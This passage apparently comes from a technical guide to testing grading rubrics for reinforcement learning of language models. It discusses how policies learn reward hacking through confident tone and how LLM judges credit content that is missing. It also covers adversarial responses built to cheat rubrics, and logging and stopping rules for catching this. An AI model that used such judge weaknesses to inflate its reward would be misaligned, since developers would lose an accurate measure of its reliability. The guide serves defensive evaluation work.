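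Before scoring anything, the author decides that a rubric passes only if every comparison comes out in the intended order for at least 90% of the questions, which is 54 out of 60 or 36 out of 40.

| Intended order | Questions | Old item | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm right above hedged right | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| Hedged right above abstention | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| Abstention above hedged wrong | 60 | 55 | 55 |
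| Hedged wrong above firm wrong | 60 | 1 | 55 |
| Unanswerable: abstention above hedged guess | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| Unanswerable: hedged guess above firm guess | 40 | 0 | 37 |

As the earlier calculations predict, the old item fails both comparisons between hedged and firm errors. It passes the other four, and an author who liked the item could have cited those if the pass mark had not been set in advance. The judge caused the remaining misses. It failed 2 of the firm right answers and 3 of the hedged right answers, and it passed 5 of the 60 wrong answers in each tone.

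The rewrite passes, though 55 out of 60 is close to the threshold. If the true rate were 90%, chance would typically move the result by about 4 percentage points, so a careful author would add more questions.

The average scores also show how reliable the policy must be before it gains by dropping a hedge. Let $G$ be the average gain from dropping the hedge on a right answer, and $L$ the average loss from dropping it on a wrong one. If both are positive, dropping the hedge raises the expected score when

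$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With the rewritten item, right answers average 5.33 points if firm and 4.50 if hedged, and wrong answers average −12.33 if firm and −4.17 if hedged. So $G$ is 0.83, $L$ is 8.17, and the threshold is 0.91, close to the intended 0.90 despite the judge's mistakes. With the old item, $L$ is negative, so there is no threshold and firm answers always score higher on average than hedged ones.

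#### Biases in the judge and the graders

Running the test again without the tone item shows how much of the bias comes from the judge. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reworded 504 scientific papers and had three language models review them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores. Adding emphatic words to the cautious versions also lowered them, so a rubric author should test hedges and emphasis separately.

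A small set of human verdicts can serve as the standard, since the people tested in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* judged answers by correctness, regardless of wording. But people also make mistakes about abstentions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters agreed on 92.5% of the correctness labels they both assigned, yet both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. A later review, done with help from an AI assistant, reclassified 247 replies as abstentions. The item's author should therefore include some clarification requests in the test and check how everyone marks them.

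#### Attacking the rubric

The ranking test covers only the answers the author thought of. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for others. One model writes a response meant to earn full marks despite a serious defect, and an independent judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now scores lower and a reviewer finds the other valid items intact.

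Rubrics built using test responses that a model wrote to cheat them picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. The figure was 72.8% when the model wrote test responses without trying to cheat the rubric, so trying to cheat it seems to help. A rubric author can try one round by asking a strong model for the worst answer that would still earn full marks, then checking whether a firm tone helped it earn them.

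### The deletion test

Judges also award points for content that the response doesn't contain. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. One response said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gave it the points.

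To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. One removed everything needed to satisfy a particular item but kept the generic statements. The other, a control, removed generic statements and kept the required content. Two judges then scored the original and edited versions.

| Judge | Awards kept without the required content | Awards kept without generic statements |
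|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge would always withdraw credit when the required content is removed and always keep it in the control. GPT-5.4-mini came closer, but it still gave credit for missing content in more than two-thirds of cases. A model made the edits and may have left traces of the content in some of them, so the true error rates could be lower.

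One such award can determine whether training makes a response more or less likely. Suppose four responses score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65, and 0.20 of the last score was awarded for content the response doesn't contain. That response is above the group's mean of 0.61, so training makes it more likely. Without the false award, it would score 0.45, below the new mean of 0.56, and training would make it less likely.

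An author should run the test on items that reward firmness and on items that reward doubt. For a dosage item, the author deletes the dose from the response and leaves "Follow the correct dose exactly." If the judge still gives the points, it is rewarding an assured tone. For "Says what is uncertain and why", the author deletes "I don't know which tablets you take" and leaves "Everyone is different." Fan and Yoon found that judges credited generic safety advice and defensive qualifications as well as empty assurances, so a team that tested only the firmness item might replace overconfidence with boilerplate caution.

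A stricter judge prompt may reduce these errors. Fan and Yoon had the judge score each item three times, for whether the response satisfies the requirement, contains the required content, and supports it, and counted only the lowest score. They also told the judge that "topical overlap, confidence, and an intention to act do not establish fulfillment", a line any rubric author could copy. When they removed these checks and a cap on unsupported claims, scores fell by 1.2 points on a set of hard HealthBench conversations and 2.6 on a dental-image benchmark. Each result comes from a single training run, so the benefit is uncertain.

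### Selecting the best of many samples

The next trial uses the policy's own answers. In best-of-N sampling, a policy writes N responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward is kept. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this needs no extra training, but that picking the top scorer can make reward hacking worse if the reward is flawed. That is a drawback in a product, but it lets a rubric's author see what the rubric favours without a training run.

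The author samples, say, 64 responses to each test question from the untrained policy and scores them all. For N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, the author picks the highest-scoring of N responses, breaking ties at random, and records how often that response is right and how often it is firm.

Suppose the policy writes half of its answers firmly, whether or not it knows the answer. On questions it never gets right, all the responses may tie on content, and a fixed bonus for decisiveness then selects a firm one whenever the sample contains one. With $N$ responses, the chance of that is $1-0.5^N$, which is 50% for one response, 94% for four, and almost 100% for sixteen. Accuracy on these questions stays at zero. Without the tone item, the selected answers would be firm only half the time. The author should separately report how often wrong selections are firm, because firmness and accuracy can rise together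 on questions the policy sometimes gets right.

Selecting the highest-scoring response from a larger sample tests an item harder. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models this selection as a competition between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If the scores of wrong answers vary widely, taking more samples can eventually reduce accuracy. A tone item adds to this variation by raising the scores of some wrong answers above others. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) also argues that what counts is how accurate the reward is among the best responses, so the item's author should read the highest-scoring responses rather than a random sample.

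A rubric that passes this trial can still fail in a long run, because selection can only find behaviour that the untrained policy already shows. The self-praise in the CHERRL experiments, for example, took hundreds of steps to spread. Judges can also fail on answers that appear late in training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that was accurate on a fixed test set but gave almost the same reward to every response in the groups sampled at step 800. Training with a smaller judge, whose rewards varied more, produced a better policy.

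### What to log during the run

The team should take each measurement in the table on the untrained policy, then repeat it at regular intervals, such as every 20 or 25 steps.

| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Hedge rate on wrong answers | falls |
| Hedge rate on right answers | rises, which suggests empty caution |
| Abstention rate on unanswerable questions | falls |
| Abstention rate on answerable questions | rises without a fall in errors |
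| Unsupported claims per answer | rises, even if the share of claims without support is steady |
| Share of items met, by type | rises for tone and layout but not for content |
| Scores from the training judge and a stronger judge | the first rises while the second falls |

A word list is a simple way to count hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) provides one that includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and skips a match if a negation appears in the three words before it. The list would miss "I don't recognise that brand", and it would count "Ibuprofen may raise blood pressure", which is a statement about the drug. It can still show a trend if someone reads a sample of answers at each check.

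The set of wrong answers changes as the policy learns, so the fairest comparison uses only questions that it got wrong at both checks. Small changes in the hedging rate may be chance. If the policy hedges in 25% of 200 wrong answers, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a fall to 12% is strong evidence of a real change, but a fall to 22% is not.

Sorting the items by type helps show which ones improved, since the total score may not. In a demonstration run in *Autorubric* (2026), scores rose most on items about style, phrasing and format, while the policy still failed some items on content and facts.

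#### The gap between two judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), who are not the *Rubric Armor* team, show in *Rubric Dropout* why a second judge is worth paying for. Every 20 steps, they scored answers to a separate set of prompts with the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. In a medical run with an 8-billion-parameter model, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

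We can't conclude much from the size of the gap alone, because one judge may be stricter than the other. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises.

At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of items newly credited by the training judge since the previous check that all three of their frontier judges rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker training judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The training reward kept rising until the end, or nearly the end, of every run, so it gave no reason to stop.

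The researchers also tested a signal that doesn't require a judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to produce such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the frontier judges' scores peaked.

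None of these comparisons will reliably expose a bad tone item. Even a stronger judge gives points to a confident error when it applies "Answers decisively" correctly, so the two judges may agree while the policy becomes overconfident. Detecting that requires the hedge and abstention rates.

### Dropping items at random

Yang and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline. At each training step, they removed a random share of the rubric's items, always leaving at least three, and scored all the responses to a prompt on the same remaining items. No single item is then guaranteed to affect the reward at every step. The table gives the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

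| Model and subject | No items dropped | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping items slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the items were dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In medicine, dropping 60% of the items did slightly worse than dropping none.

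The medical gains may be partly chance, because almost every figure comes from a single run. The 4B medical run with half the items dropped scored 26.2 at first, but only 23.1 when the researchers repeated it, no better than the run with the full rubric. The science gains for the largest model are bigger, but they also come from single runs.

The researchers didn't test tone items separately, but random dropping would probably be a weak defence against them. If a group of answers ties on everything except tone, dropping the tone item half the time removes half of the updates towards firmness and leaves the rest at full strength. Near-duplicate items weaken the defence further. If three separate items reward "decisive", "confident" and "authoritative" answers, all three are dropped together in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues addressed this by dropping similarly worded items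 together, which raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Randomly dropping items can also undermine a good one. If the bonus for firm right answers and the deduction for firm wrong ones are separate items, some steps will include the bonus without the deduction. On those steps, firmness will raise the expected score however unreliable the model is. The two items should be kept or dropped together.

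### Separate test questions and a rule for stopping

The questions used to measure calibration and abstention must stay out of training. Otherwise the policy could learn to say "I don't know" to those questions while still guessing at others, and test scores would improve without any benefit to users. Training on different unanswerable questions is fine.

Overlap between training and evaluation prompts is easy to miss. Yang and colleagues evaluated their science models on a benchmark that had also supplied training material, and only 368 of its 703 validation prompts were absent from the training set. A team should search for paraphrases as well as exact copies. It should also keep a second set of questions for a final check, because repeatedly using one set to choose between model versions gradually fits the choice to that set.

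The team should write down its rule for stopping before the run starts, when nobody has a promising reward curve to defend. It might stop if any of these holds at two checks in a row:

- The hedge rate on wrong answers is less than two-thirds of its starting value.
- The abstention rate on unanswerable questions is more than 10 percentage points below its starting value.
- The stronger judge's score is falling while the training judge's score is rising.

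These thresholds are examples, and a team with few test questions would need wider ones. Requiring two checks reduces the risk of stopping because of chance. After a stop, the team can resume training from the last version saved before the first warning, without the tone item. If the hedges still disappear, the judge's bias is a likely cause, and the team should fix that before training further.
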